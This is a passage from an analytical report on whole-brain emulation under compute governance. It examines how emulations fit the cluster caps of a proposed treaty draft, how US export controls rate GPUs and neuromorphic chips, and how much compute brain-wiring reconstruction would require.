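Fugaku's nodes, for example, have 32 gigabytes of fast memory each and count as only 0.014 H100-equivalents. About 1,160 of them would fit under the cap and hold 37 terabytes, 29 times as much as sixteen H100s. This is plenty for a mouse brain emulation that learns, but a human emulation would need roughly 100 times as much memory.

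Ordinary servers come closer to fitting an emulation under the cap. A server with 6 terabytes of standard memory and processors rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic would count as 0.04 H100-equivalents, so nearly 400 would fit, with a combined 2.4 petabytes of memory. That is enough for a frozen human emulation, but a learning one would need about 50% more.

An emulation that fits within the limit would run much slower than real time. At one spike per second, the five-compartment brain moves about 11 petabytes through memory for each simulated second. If each server can read at most 0.9 terabytes per second, and scattered reads achieve 10 to 30% of that, one simulated second takes about 100 to 300 seconds. A day of experience would take about three to ten months. Putting the synapses on flash drives attached to a few GPUs would require fewer servers but make the emulation much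 slower still.

It is unclear whether the draft would permit the 400 servers. Their capacity is under the limit, but an inspector could reasonably call them a supercomputer, and the list of examples includes all supercomputers.

### Splitting an emulation across sites

An operator could instead try to spread the emulation over many small sites, each with sixteen H100s. If the emulation needs 3.5 petabytes of memory, this would take about 2,750 sites, each simulating around 31 million neurons. The chips alone would cost about $1.4 billion at 2025 prices.

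The sites would have to deliver each spike before it is due to take effect. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, a spike sent over a connection with the shortest possible delay must arrive before the next step. Light travels about 20 kilometres through optical fibre in 0.1 milliseconds, so two sites that share such a connection would have to be less than 20 kilometres apart to run in real time, even with instant switching. Inside LineShine, a message takes about one microsecond per hop, a hundredth of a time step.

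Delays in real axons leave some time to send spikes between sites. Feng and colleagues report delays of 1 to 354 time steps in their model, with an average of 76. If a step is 0.1 milliseconds, a spike has 7.6 milliseconds on average to arrive, enough for light to travel 1,500 kilometres through optical fibre. An operator could therefore keep tightly connected neurons on one site and divide the brain along its long-range connections. But this would work poorly with 2,750 pieces, because each would hold well under a cubic centimetre of brain and many short connections would cross between pieces.

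Running an emulation more slowly leaves more time for sites to communicate. At a hundredth of real time, each time step takes 10 milliseconds, so sites 2,000 kilometres apart could in principle exchange spikes every step.

Running the emulation more slowly also reduces the traffic per second, which is the harder problem. In CerebroSim, each process simulates about 290,000 neurons and sends their spikes to 19,000 other processes on average, about 6% of the total. If each spike took up 4 bytes and had to reach 6% of the 2,750 sites, and each neuron fired once per second, one simulated second would produce about 490 terabits of traffic. The draft's limit of 25 gigabits per second applies to the combined bandwidth between all the servers in a network, so sending that traffic would take more than five hours. Even if better filtering cut the traffic tenfold, one simulated day would take over five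 years.

On a more generous reading, the limit allows each site 25 gigabits per second and would slow the emulation only about sevenfold. The notes somewhat support this reading, since they justify the figure as faster than internet connections outside data centres.

An emulation split across 2,750 sites would still be illegal without supervision. The draft treats chips "networked to perform workloads together" as a single cluster however slow their links are, and sites running one brain clearly fit that description. It also forbids governments to break up clusters to avoid the cap, and it bans rotating small unmonitored stockpiles between sites to defeat monitoring. The operators would probably be caught, because they would have to buy 44,000 H100s and send constant traffic between thousands of sites.

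### A ban or a duty of supervision

The draft allows large clusters as long as they are in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues expect these clusters to run existing AI models and do work unrelated to AI. A human emulation in a declared facility would therefore be legal even though it would exceed the cap by a factor of thousands, if it followed the rules on training and research.

The practical burden would be heavier for small projects than for large ones. Anyone with tens of thousands of chips needs a large data centre anyway, and the draft lets existing data centres stay where they are, under private ownership. Governments must register the chips in each cluster, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A laboratory with 40 H100s for a learning mouse might have to hand them over to a larger facility and use them remotely. This would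 be inconvenient but wouldn't stop the work, and Scher and colleagues point out that researchers already use chips remotely when they rent cloud computing.

Under an outright ban on large clusters, achieved by shutting down chip production and destroying existing chips, a human emulation could run only in the very slow form that fits on ordinary servers, if regulators left those alone. Scher and colleagues consider this option, which would make it much slower for anyone to break the agreement, but decide that the benefit isn't clearly worth losing the chips' legitimate uses.

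Supervision could also become a ban in practice. The technical body may restrict how fast chips compute, read memory and communicate with each other, as well as the precision of their arithmetic. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the links between chips so that they can run AI models but not train them, since training needs much more bandwidth. Slow links would also hamper a brain emulation, because its chips have to exchange spikes throughout the run. Each LineShine node has 1.6 terabits per second of network bandwidth, 64 times the 25 gigabits per second in the draft's definition. Allowing only high-precision arithmetic would slow AI training but have almost no effect on a 64-bit brain simulator.

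If the technical body concludes that it can't verify what a cluster is doing, the operators must switch the chips off until it can. An emulated person running on those chips would be paused for an unknown length of time.

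## Classifying simulation hardware under chip export controls

Cluster caps add up all the chips on a site, while US export controls mostly rate each chip separately when it crosses a border. A Chinese laboratory would need a US licence for nearly all the Nvidia data-centre GPUs useful for running an emulation. It could instead use spiking-neuron chips, which score very low on the US metrics.

### How the rules rate a chip

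The main metric is Total Processing Performance, or TPP. The current definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. This is the basic step in multiplying matrices. The formula is:

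TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and the formula doubles it because datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, or 990 trillion FLOP/s, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

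A chip that handles several number formats is classified by the format that gives the highest TPP. This disadvantages brain simulation, because an H100 rated at its 32-bit speed would have a TPP of only about 2,100. Its 16-bit speed gives it a TPP of 15,840, so a neuroscientist who never uses that mode still needs a licence for the chip.

The second metric, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops buyers from getting around a TPP limit with a larger number of small, advanced chips. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.5. Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so the density limits don't apply to chips with older, flat transistors. Chipmakers mostly switched to raised, fin-shaped transistors at around 16 nanometres.

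| TPP | Performance density | Control entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Both entries require a licence for China. Chips below 4,800 TPP are exempt if their makers don't design or market them for data centres, and consumer chips above that threshold can qualify for a licence exception. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming GPU that simulated a square millimetre of cortex nearly four times faster than real time, has a TPP of about 5,300, so it can qualify for the exception.

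### Memory and whole computers

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips exported from the United States that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker sells to US users, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before export.

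Nvidia's H200 qualifies and has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. An emulation with 3.5 petabytes of synaptic data would therefore fit on about 25,000 H200s instead of 44,000 H100s. Exporters must report a chip's memory capacity, but the rule doesn't limit it. A limit on bandwidth would slow a simulation that has to fetch scattered synapses, but a chip with a lot of slower memory would still meet the limit.

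An older metric, Adjusted Peak Performance, applies to whole computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed on it in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into effect. Exporters multiply each processor's peak speed in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others, then add up the results to get a total in weighted teraflops. The limit has risen several times, and recent versions of the control list set it at 70.

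Three H100s exceed that limit, at about 31 weighted teraflops each. One node of LineShine, the machine that ran CerebroSim, also exceeds it. Chips with no 64-bit floating-point units, which include most neuromorphic chips, add nothing to the total, however many neurons they can simulate.

A separate rule restricts supplies to any supercomputer in China that can perform at least 10^17 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic within a set volume. About 2,900 H100s would reach that speed, so a site with enough H100s to emulate a human brain would probably count as a supercomputer under the rule.

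### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent remote access to chips in Malaysia or elsewhere that they could not have imported. They could do this because, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

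The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended this on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one. The firm lists no change to the chip limits in the table above.

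An emulation that can learn would need 35,000 to 70,000 H100s, which is 46 to 92 times the threshold. A mouse brain with plasticity needs at most about 52 H100s, so a Chinese laboratory could still rent enough capacity for it. The Bureau justifies the rule by the danger of advanced AI models, but the rule applies according to the amount of computing power, whatever the customer does with it. The Bureau specifically exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because they don't pose the same threat. A brain simulation above the threshold would need a license, which officials decide on case by case.

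The threshold applies only to chips subject to the advanced-chip controls. If a data centre contained only chips below the TPP and density limits, a Chinese customer could rent any amount of it.

### Chips built to run neurons

SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, is a computer whose chips each have 18 small ARM processors, similar to those in old mobile phones. The chips are made on a 130-nanometre process, draw about one watt each and were meant to simulate around 16,000 simple neurons each in real time. Schöfmann and colleagues report that SpiNNaker was designed for one-millisecond steps, while the standard cortex benchmark uses 0.1-millisecond steps. At first it ran the benchmark 20 times slower than real time. It later reached real time on 12 boards of 48 chips, after its programmers redistributed the synaptic work specifically for that model. Each chip then simulated only about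 134 neurons, because each neuron in the benchmark has nearly 3,900 synapses.

SpiNNaker2, developed with the Technical University of Dresden, has 152 ARM cores per chip, of a more modern design than its predecessor's. Each chip is made on a 22-nanometre process and has 2 gigabytes of memory beside it. At 1,000 neurons per core, one chip can run about 150,000 neurons. Each core also has a small unit for multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers, so the same machine can run ordinary neural networks.

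Intel's Loihi 2 is a more specialised chip that holds up to a million neurons. Its 128 cores process spikes directly and keep synapses in on-chip memory. Intel makes it on its Intel 4 process, the company's equivalent of a 5-nanometre or 4-nanometre node. In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a system it built for Sandia National Laboratories. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel says it can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain.

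BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits whose voltages imitate those of neurons. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that each chip holds only 131,072 synapses, so even the cortex benchmark would need more than 2,000 chips.

Other teams use field-programmable chips, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The neuroAIx system ran the benchmark 20 times faster than real time on 35 boards, and a single Intel Agilex 7 chip has run it slightly faster than real time. Changing the neuron model on such a chip often means regenerating its circuit design, which takes much longer than recompiling a program.

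Companies such as Graphcore built AI accelerators with large on-chip memory. Schöfmann and colleagues' record run on four Graphcore chips used about 11,400 joules in roughly 40 seconds, or about 72 watts per chip.

### Ratings and chip counts

The next table rates each design using the peak speeds its makers give. The last column gives the number of chips needed to store 170 trillion synapses that never change. For Agilex 7, neuroAIx, SpiNNaker and Graphcore, the chip count is based on the number of synapses per chip in the benchmark run, which may not have filled the memory. For SpiNNaker2 and the H100, it is based on an assumed 10 bytes per synapse.

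| Chip | Process | Neurons per chip | Power per chip | TPP | Needs a licence under 3A090? | Chips for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 130 nm | 16,000 by design, 134 in benchmark | 1 W | Under 1 | No | 330 million |
| SpiNNaker2 | 22 nm | 150,000 | A few watts | About 50 | No | 850,000 |
| Loihi 2 | Intel 4 | Up to 1 million | About 2 W | About 140 | No | 1.5 million |
| neuroAIx (Virtex-7) | 28 nm | 2,200 | 26 W | About 130 | No | 20 million |
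| Agilex 7 | 10 nm | 77,000 | 11 to 25 W | A few hundred | No | 570,000 |
| Graphcore Bow | 7 nm | 19,000 | 72 W | 5,600 | Yes | 2.3 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm class | 4 million | 700 W | 15,840 | Yes | 21,000 |

Synapses determine most of these counts. A human brain's neurons would fit on 75 Hala Points, but storing 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,330. Those 1,330 Hala Points would draw 3.5 megawatts, compared with about 15 megawatts for 21,000 H100s. None of the 1.5 million chips in the Hala Points would need a licence under 3A090.

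Intel states that Hala Point performs up to 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second on conventional neural networks, or about 17 trillion per Loihi 2 chip. Multiplying by the bit length of 8 gives the chip a rating of 139. If Intel counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation, the rating doubles but is still far below 1,600.

The chip's rating is low partly because it is small, with 31 square millimetres of silicon against the H100's 814. The 1,330 Hala Points would have the same combined TPP as about 13,400 H100s, a third fewer than would be needed to store the same synapses. The two designs therefore have fairly similar total TPP for the same synapse storage.

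TPP is much worse at predicting speed. Delivering a spike to a synapse takes an addition but no multiplication, so a design with many adders and few multipliers would have a very low TPP. One Hala Point has the TPP of ten H100s. If Intel's claimed twentyfold speed holds for neurons that fire once a second, Hala Point delivers about 2.6 trillion spikes to synapses per second. Ten H100s would deliver 50 to 140 billion under the 2026 memo's memory-bandwidth assumptions. Hala Point would therefore be roughly 20 to 50 times faster than H100s with the same total TPP, although this compares a manufacturer's claim with a rough estimate.

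### Which emulations could run on them

The chips in the table are best at simulating point neurons. Loihi 2 lets programmers write their own neuron equations, but it uses whole-number arithmetic and stores weights in at most 8 bits. Each core must fit its neurons and synapses into a few hundred kilobytes, so more complex neurons would leave room for fewer synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues found that 16-bit weights still gave accurate results for the cortex benchmark, but that network has random connections and no plasticity. Nobody has shown that 8-bit weights would preserve what a scanned brain has learned.

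SpiNNaker2 is more flexible because its cores are ordinary processors that can calculate in 32-bit floating-point numbers. A chip reaches about 46 billion FLOP/s at 300 megahertz, with at best one operation per clock cycle. The 850,000 chips needed to store a human brain's synapses would reach 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, just enough to run event-driven point neurons in real time. Five-compartment neurons would run at least eight times slower than real time on those chips, and running them in real time would take about seven million chips.

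A loophole for neuromorphic chips would therefore mostly help point-neuron emulations, which are the least likely to be faithful. If point neurons turn out to be good enough, a Chinese laboratory could in principle build a human-scale machine without any chip covered by 3A090. If an emulation needs detailed dendrites, the laboratory would want processors that are fast at general arithmetic, and these usually have a high TPP.

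### The argument that neuromorphic chips escape

In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that current AI regulation doesn't suit brain-inspired hardware. A neuromorphic chip computes only when spikes arrive and performs few operations that resemble FLOPs, so a FLOP count is a poor guide to its abilities. They warn that export controls based on compute "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips", and that countries could end up with uneven rules.

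Their main evidence is a comparison of IBM's NorthPole with the H100. Sixteen NorthPole cards running a language model with three billion parameters produced 28,356 tokens (word fragments) per second at 42 watts per card. That was about 73 times as many tokens per watt as an H100 produced.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the NorthPole system processed 28 requests at once with 4-bit numbers, while the H100 handled one request at a time with 16-bit activations, which gives quick answers but leaves most of a GPU idle. NorthPole is also a poor example of a chip that FLOP-like metrics can't measure, because it is not a spiking chip. Schöfmann and colleagues class it as a machine-learning accelerator. IBM puts its speed at a little over 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and it has about 800 square millimetres of silicon. If IBM counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations,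 the chip's TPP is about 1,700 and its density is around 2, so it would not be controlled. If IBM counts each one as a single operation, both figures double and the chip would fall under 3A090.b.

The spiking chips Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are far below every threshold in export control entry 3A090. The thresholds apply per chip, so they don't limit how many a buyer can order. Purely analogue designs may fall outside the entry, because it covers only integrated circuits with digital processing units.

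China also designs such chips itself. In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, a machine built with 960 of the university's own Darwin 3 chips. It has more than two billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 watts. About 1,700 of these machines could hold as many synapses as a human brain. American export controls could affect such a project only through the factories and tools that make its chips.

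### The argument that the rules would follow

The Bureau of Industry and Security has changed its metrics before when chipmakers designed around them. Its 2022 rule combined a chip's processing speed with the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower links. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those criteria with the TPP and density limits used today. The Bureau added memory bandwidth as a criterion in January 2026 and total computing power supplied to a customer in November. If Chinese laboratories began using millions of spiking chips for something that worried the US government, the Bureau could add a limit on synaptic operations per second without a new law.

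Existing rules already cover some of this hardware. The Bureau's list of chip types that 3A090 can cover includes neural processors, in-memory processors and field-programmable chips, so a chip that meets the performance limits is covered even if it is not a GPU. Loihi 2's performance density of about 4.5 is high enough for 3A090.b, but the chip falls outside that control because its TPP is under 1,600. A chip with the same design and about 360 square millimetres of silicon, less than half the size of an H100, would reach 1,600 and need a licence.

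A foundry making an advanced logic chip at 16 nanometres or finer must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise. It can show this with a specification from an approved designer or, in some cases, by certifying that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Loihi 2 has about 2.3 billion, so a chip like it easily meets that limit. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrows the routes for designers without approval, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. A Chinese neuromorphic company ordering a large chip from a foreign foundry could therefore have trouble even if the chip's TPP is low. The presumption doesn't apply to chips made at 22 nanometres with flat transistors, such as SpiNNaker2.

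The control list also has much older entries for "neural network integrated circuits" and "neural computers", neither of which has a performance threshold. The neural computer entry covers devices that mimic neurons and whose hardware can change the strength and number of its connections in response to earlier data, which is close to a description of plasticity. Loihi 2 can update its synapses on the chip, so it fits this definition better than any GPU does, and TPP alone may not settle whether a rack of them needs a licence for export to China. Large field-programmable chips can also need a licence because of the speed of their data links.

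One of the two replacement metrics that Kashif and colleagues propose is the energy a chip uses to produce one output on a standard benchmark. They report that Loihi 2 needs about 0.0025 millijoules to classify an image of a handwritten digit, while GPUs of similar accuracy need 10 to 30 millijoules. This metric would be hard to apply to an emulation, which runs continuously and has no natural unit of output. Energy per synaptic event would fit better, and researchers already publish it. In the benchmark results that Schöfmann and colleagues collected, it ranges from 601 nanojoules for SpiNNaker to 13 nanojoules for the Graphcore chips and 9 nanojoules for an estimate covering only the Agilex chip. At 13 nanojoules per event and one spike per second, emulating a human brain's synapses would take about 2.2 megawatts. But some studies measure power for the chip alone and others for the whole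 board, so a regulator would first have to standardise the test.

Their other metric is the share of a chip's synapses that change over a given period. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag when a learning rule updates a synapse, and sampling these flags would show how much the network is learning without revealing its weights. An emulation would score zero if its synapses were frozen and would always score above zero if they were plastic. Many ordinary adaptive systems would also always score above zero, so the metric could distinguish a network that is learning from one that is only running, but it could not identify a brain emulation.

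### Spiking chips under the MIRI draft

The treaty draft from Scher and colleagues is much broader. It covers chips made at 28 nanometres or finer, and others that could be repurposed for AI. Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 and both field-programmable designs in the table meet the first test. The original SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS-2, which uses a 65-nanometre process, do not. The second test might not cover them either, since they would be far too slow to train a modern AI model.

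Covered chips can still operate without supervision if their combined capacity is below the cap of 16 H100-equivalents. One Hala Point counts as about ten H100-equivalents. It can store 128 billion synapses, close to the 130 billion estimated for a mouse brain, so a laboratory could run a mouse-scale network of point neurons without inspection. Two Hala Points would exceed the cap. A human-scale network would need about 840 times the cap on Loihi 2 and about 160 times the cap on SpiNNaker2.

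Chips made on older processes would not be a practical way around the draft for a human-scale emulation. At the density of the benchmark run, the emulation would need 330 million SpiNNaker chips, drawing about 330 megawatts, or 1.3 billion BrainScaleS-2 chips. Denser designs at 32 nanometres or coarser might reduce these numbers considerably, because SpiNNaker's chips date from around 2010 and were not optimised for memory. But an order for tens of millions of custom chips would be hard to hide from chip factory inspectors.

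## Reconstructing a brain's wiring and fitting the model under the same limits

Before an emulation can run, researchers must scan a brain, trace its wiring in the images and find the constants in its neurons' equations. Much of this work uses the same GPUs as AI training. Tracing the neurons of a human brain would take about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, even with an efficient method. An event-driven five-compartment emulation running at 10^18 FLOP/s would use that much in 25 years.

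### From tissue to aligned images

Researchers preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide, so the images need a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. At 10 nanometres in every direction, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). At two bytes per voxel that is 2.4 zettabytes, or about 15% of Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for the world's digital storage in 2025. They also report a compression method that shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the later steps, which would leave about 19 exabytes, an amount that large cloud companies handle.

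The fastest microscopes have 91 electron beams and average 100 to 200 million voxels per second, including downtime. Twenty of them would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. One microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain at the higher speed, so finishing in a decade would take about 19,000 microscopes. Compute limits don't apply to microscopes, and a slow scan gives the computers more time to process the images.

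Reconstruction starts with aligning the images of the sections. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick, and misaligned images are a major cause of later tracing errors. *Petascale pipeline for precise alignment of images from serial section electron microscopy* gives a rare published account of the compute this takes, for two volumes of mouse cortex totalling just over 1.1 cubic millimetres. Cracks and folds had shifted the tissue by up to 10 micrometres, nearly 1,000 times the width of the fibres the images had to show. Alignment took 230 hours on an average of 1,200 Nvidia T4 GPUs.

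A T4 is rated at 65 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so those chips count as about 79 H100-equivalents, five times the cap in the MIRI draft. Sixteen H100s would need about 47 days to do the same work. If compute scales with volume, the same work would take about 940 H100-years for a mouse brain and 2.3 million for a human brain.

These figures probably greatly overestimate the arithmetic. Chip-hours include time the chips spent waiting for data, the software was a preliminary version, and the images had a resolution of 4 nanometres, with about six times as many pixels per section as at 10 nanometres. Even so, alignment could easily take more chip time than tracing the neurons.

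### Tracing the neurons

In the next step, segmentation, a neural network identifies the voxels that belong to the same cell. One of the most accurate methods is the flood-filling network, developed mainly at Google. It starts from a single voxel inside a cell and takes as input a box of 33 × 33 × 17 voxels around it, along with a record of which voxels it has already assigned to that cell. The network predicts which other voxels in the box belong to the cell, and the program then moves the box to wherever the cell seems to continue. When it finds no further places to move the box, it starts on another cell.

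Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues (2016), in *Flood-Filling Networks*, tested their network on a block of zebra finch brain with about 69 million voxels. It traced 98.5% of the path segments correctly and never merged two cells, while the best conventional pipeline traced 96.3% correctly. But it used 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP, against 1.4 × 10^14 for the conventional pipeline's main network. It used more because it works through the block in overlapping boxes, so it processes each voxel several times, and because it has to trace the two or three cells in a typical box separately.

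Those totals work out at 66 million and 2 million FLOP per voxel. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard way of reporting FLOP per cubic micrometre, so a whole-brain estimate has to rely on a few measurements like these.

Newer methods need less compute. In *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation*, Sheridan, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict, for each voxel, whether its neighbours belong to the same cell. It also had to predict the cell's local shape, such as its size and direction, which forced it to use more of the image than the nearest membrane. The network processes the volume block by block instead of tracing cells one at a time, and a program that needs less compute then groups the voxels into cells. They found that this method needed about a hundredth of the FLOP of flood-filling for similar overall accuracy.

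The method that uses less compute, however, merged separate cells more often than flood-filling did. It also traced a shorter average length of fibre without an error, 13.5 micrometres compared with 16.7. The extra work of correcting its errors may therefore offset some of the compute it saves.

The table applies these compute figures to whole brains at 10 nanometres. The third row assumes a hundredth of the compute used for flood-filling, and the last row is a hypothetical target.

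| Method | FLOP per voxel | Mouse brain | Human brain | Human brain on sixteen H100s | H100s to finish a human brain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood-filling, 2016 | 6.6 × 10^7 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^28 | 160,000 years | 260,000 |
| Boundary detection, 2016 | 2 × 10^6 | 1 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 4,800 years | 7,700 |
| Neighbour and shape prediction, 2022 | 6.6 × 10^5 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^26 | 1,600 years | 2,600 |
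| Hypothetical | 10^4 | 5 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 24 years | 38 |

A small cluster could reconstruct a human brain's wiring at 10^4 FLOP per voxel, but the most efficient method measured uses 66 times as much. Using coarser images for large structures, such as thick axons, could close part of the gap. This made flood-filling five times faster, and Sheridan and colleagues expect their own method to gain from it too. Even after a fivefold speedup, reaching 10^4 FLOP per voxel would require a further thirteenfold improvement.

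The table assumes that the chips reach their rated speed. This assumption is more accurate for segmentation than for a running emulation, because segmentation, like AI training, consists mostly of dense multiplications. Sheridan and colleagues separately estimated that flood-filling a mouse brain would take 1,000 GPUs about 226 years. Combined with the FLOP count in the table, that implies about 5 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which is realistic for the hardware of the time.

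Reconstructing a fruit fly's brain takes much less computation. The brain has about 50 trillion voxels, so flood-filling it would take around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or two and a half days on sixteen H100s at full speed. Google used thousands of its own AI chips for this, according to VentureBeat, but a laboratory under the cap could use fewer chips and take a little longer.

### Finding synapses and correcting errors

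Once the cells have been identified, computers still have to find the synapses to complete the wiring diagram. One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about a billion synapses. According to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*, a person searching the images by hand needs about 0.1 hours per cubic micrometre, or 100 million hours for that cubic millimetre. Neural networks now do most of this work. They make another pass over the same voxels, so they should need a similar amount of compute to boundary detection.

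Someone then has to correct the program's errors. It may have split one neuron into several pieces or joined two into one, and a single wrong join can attach thousands of synapses to the wrong cell. Zanichelli and colleagues call this proofreading the biggest bottleneck in mapping mammalian brains. By their figures, checking the local axon of one large mouse neuron takes about 40 hours. People have fully proofread only about 1,700 of the 100,000 neurons in MICrONS, a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and about 100 of the 16,000 in H01, a sample of human cortex.

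AI is quickly reducing this work. PATHFINDER, a system from 2025, proposes many ways of joining the fragments and uses a second network to judge whether each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images of mouse cortex, though it has yet to be shown to work as well on other data. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on people's corrections to the reconstruction of the male fruit fly's nervous system. The model gave 90% of the benefit of a guided proofreading process for 20% of the cost. In a second test it attached 200,000 loose fragments automatically, saving about four years of one person's work. But this raised the share of connections in the finished map by only 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that much of the remaining work lies in very small pieces.

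*Probe-EM* (2026) cut manual proofreading time by 33.4% with a checking step that needs no training of its own. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tests whether general-purpose language models can proofread. If they can, a laboratory could use an existing model, and proofreading would add no training compute.

AI would have to do nearly all the proofreading for a human brain. Proofreading only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex, at 40 hours each, would take people about 3.8 million working years even after an 84-fold speed-up. One minute of H100 time per neuron would take about 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than the lowest measured compute for segmentation. An hour per neuron would take 6 × 10^28 FLOP, comparable to flood-filling. The compute for the whole reconstruction may therefore depend more on how hard the errors are to fix than on the compute per voxel.

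Another approach would give each neuron its own molecular barcode, so that software could match distant pieces of a cell without following it through every section. Zanichelli and colleagues think this could avoid much of the proofreading, but nobody can yet label nearly all the neurons in a mammal's brain. Barcoding would also produce more data, since imaging 30 colours instead of one gives 30 times as many voxel values.

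### Small training runs and a lot of inference

Nearly all of this compute is inference, which means running a trained network on new images. Januszewski and colleagues trained their network on 32 Nvidia K40 GPUs, each rated at 4.3 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Even a full year of training at that speed would use only 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The MIRI draft requires approval at 10^22 FLOP, so the training would stay below that threshold even if inspectors counted each 32-bit operation as two.

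The amount of labelled tissue is also small. Sheridan and colleagues trained networks on about 200 cubic micrometres of zebra finch brain and applied them to a region thousands of times larger. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes a method that swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. Its proofread reference block was much larger than Sheridan's training sample, but still only about 84,000 cubic micrometres, less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. New types of tissue and microscope may need fresh training, and each round of corrections can improve the next network, but the MIRI draft sets its limits for each run separately.

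Cumulative thresholds therefore hardly affect reconstruction. European law restricts it even less, because a network that only segments brain images is not a general-purpose model.

The size of the cluster matters much more. Under the sixteen-chip cap, segmenting a mouse brain would take about eight months with the 2022 method, but aligning it would take nearly 60 years with the software used for mouse cortex. *Scaling Distributed Training of Flood-Filling Networks on HPC Infrastructure for Brain Mapping* (2019) describes speeding up the training on supercomputers. These would need supervision too, although a laboratory could train more slowly on a few chips.

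Reconstruction is easy to divide. Sheridan and colleagues cut the volume into blocks and processed them in parallel, and their chips had little need to communicate, unlike chips running an emulation. Twenty universities could each reconstruct a different part of a mouse brain on sixteen H100s. If their chips weren't connected during the work, the universities could reasonably argue that they were separate clusters, though inspectors might treat a coordinated project as an attempt to avoid the cap.

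Under the US rule on remote access, a Chinese laboratory could rent just under 758 H100s abroad without the data centre's supplier needing a licence. That would be enough to align a mouse brain in about 15 months. Neuromorphic chips would help little, because segmentation needs the dense arithmetic that export controls measure.

For a human brain, the machine that runs the emulation could also do most of the reconstruction. A plastic emulation needs the memory of roughly 50,000 H100s. At rated speed, those chips could segment the images in about six months with the 2022 method, but aligning the images with the software used for mouse cortex would take 45 years. So anyone with permission to run a human emulation in a declared facility would probably have the hardware to trace the brain's wiring, provided that alignment comes to need much less compute.

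### Finding the constants

A wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation needs. It shows where a synapse is and how big it is but gives only indirect evidence of its strength, and electron microscope images mostly don't show the cell's ion channels. Model fitting means adjusting the unknown synapse strengths and ion channel properties until the simulated neurons behave like recorded ones.

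Modellers used to fit models by hand, changing a few constants until the simulated voltage looked right. Later they used genetic algorithms, which simulate many candidate sets of constants, keep those that best match the recordings, mix and alter them, and repeat. Newer simulators such as Jaxley are differentiable, so they can calculate how a small change in each constant would change the error. They can then adjust all the constants at once by gradient descent, the method AI developers use to train neural networks.

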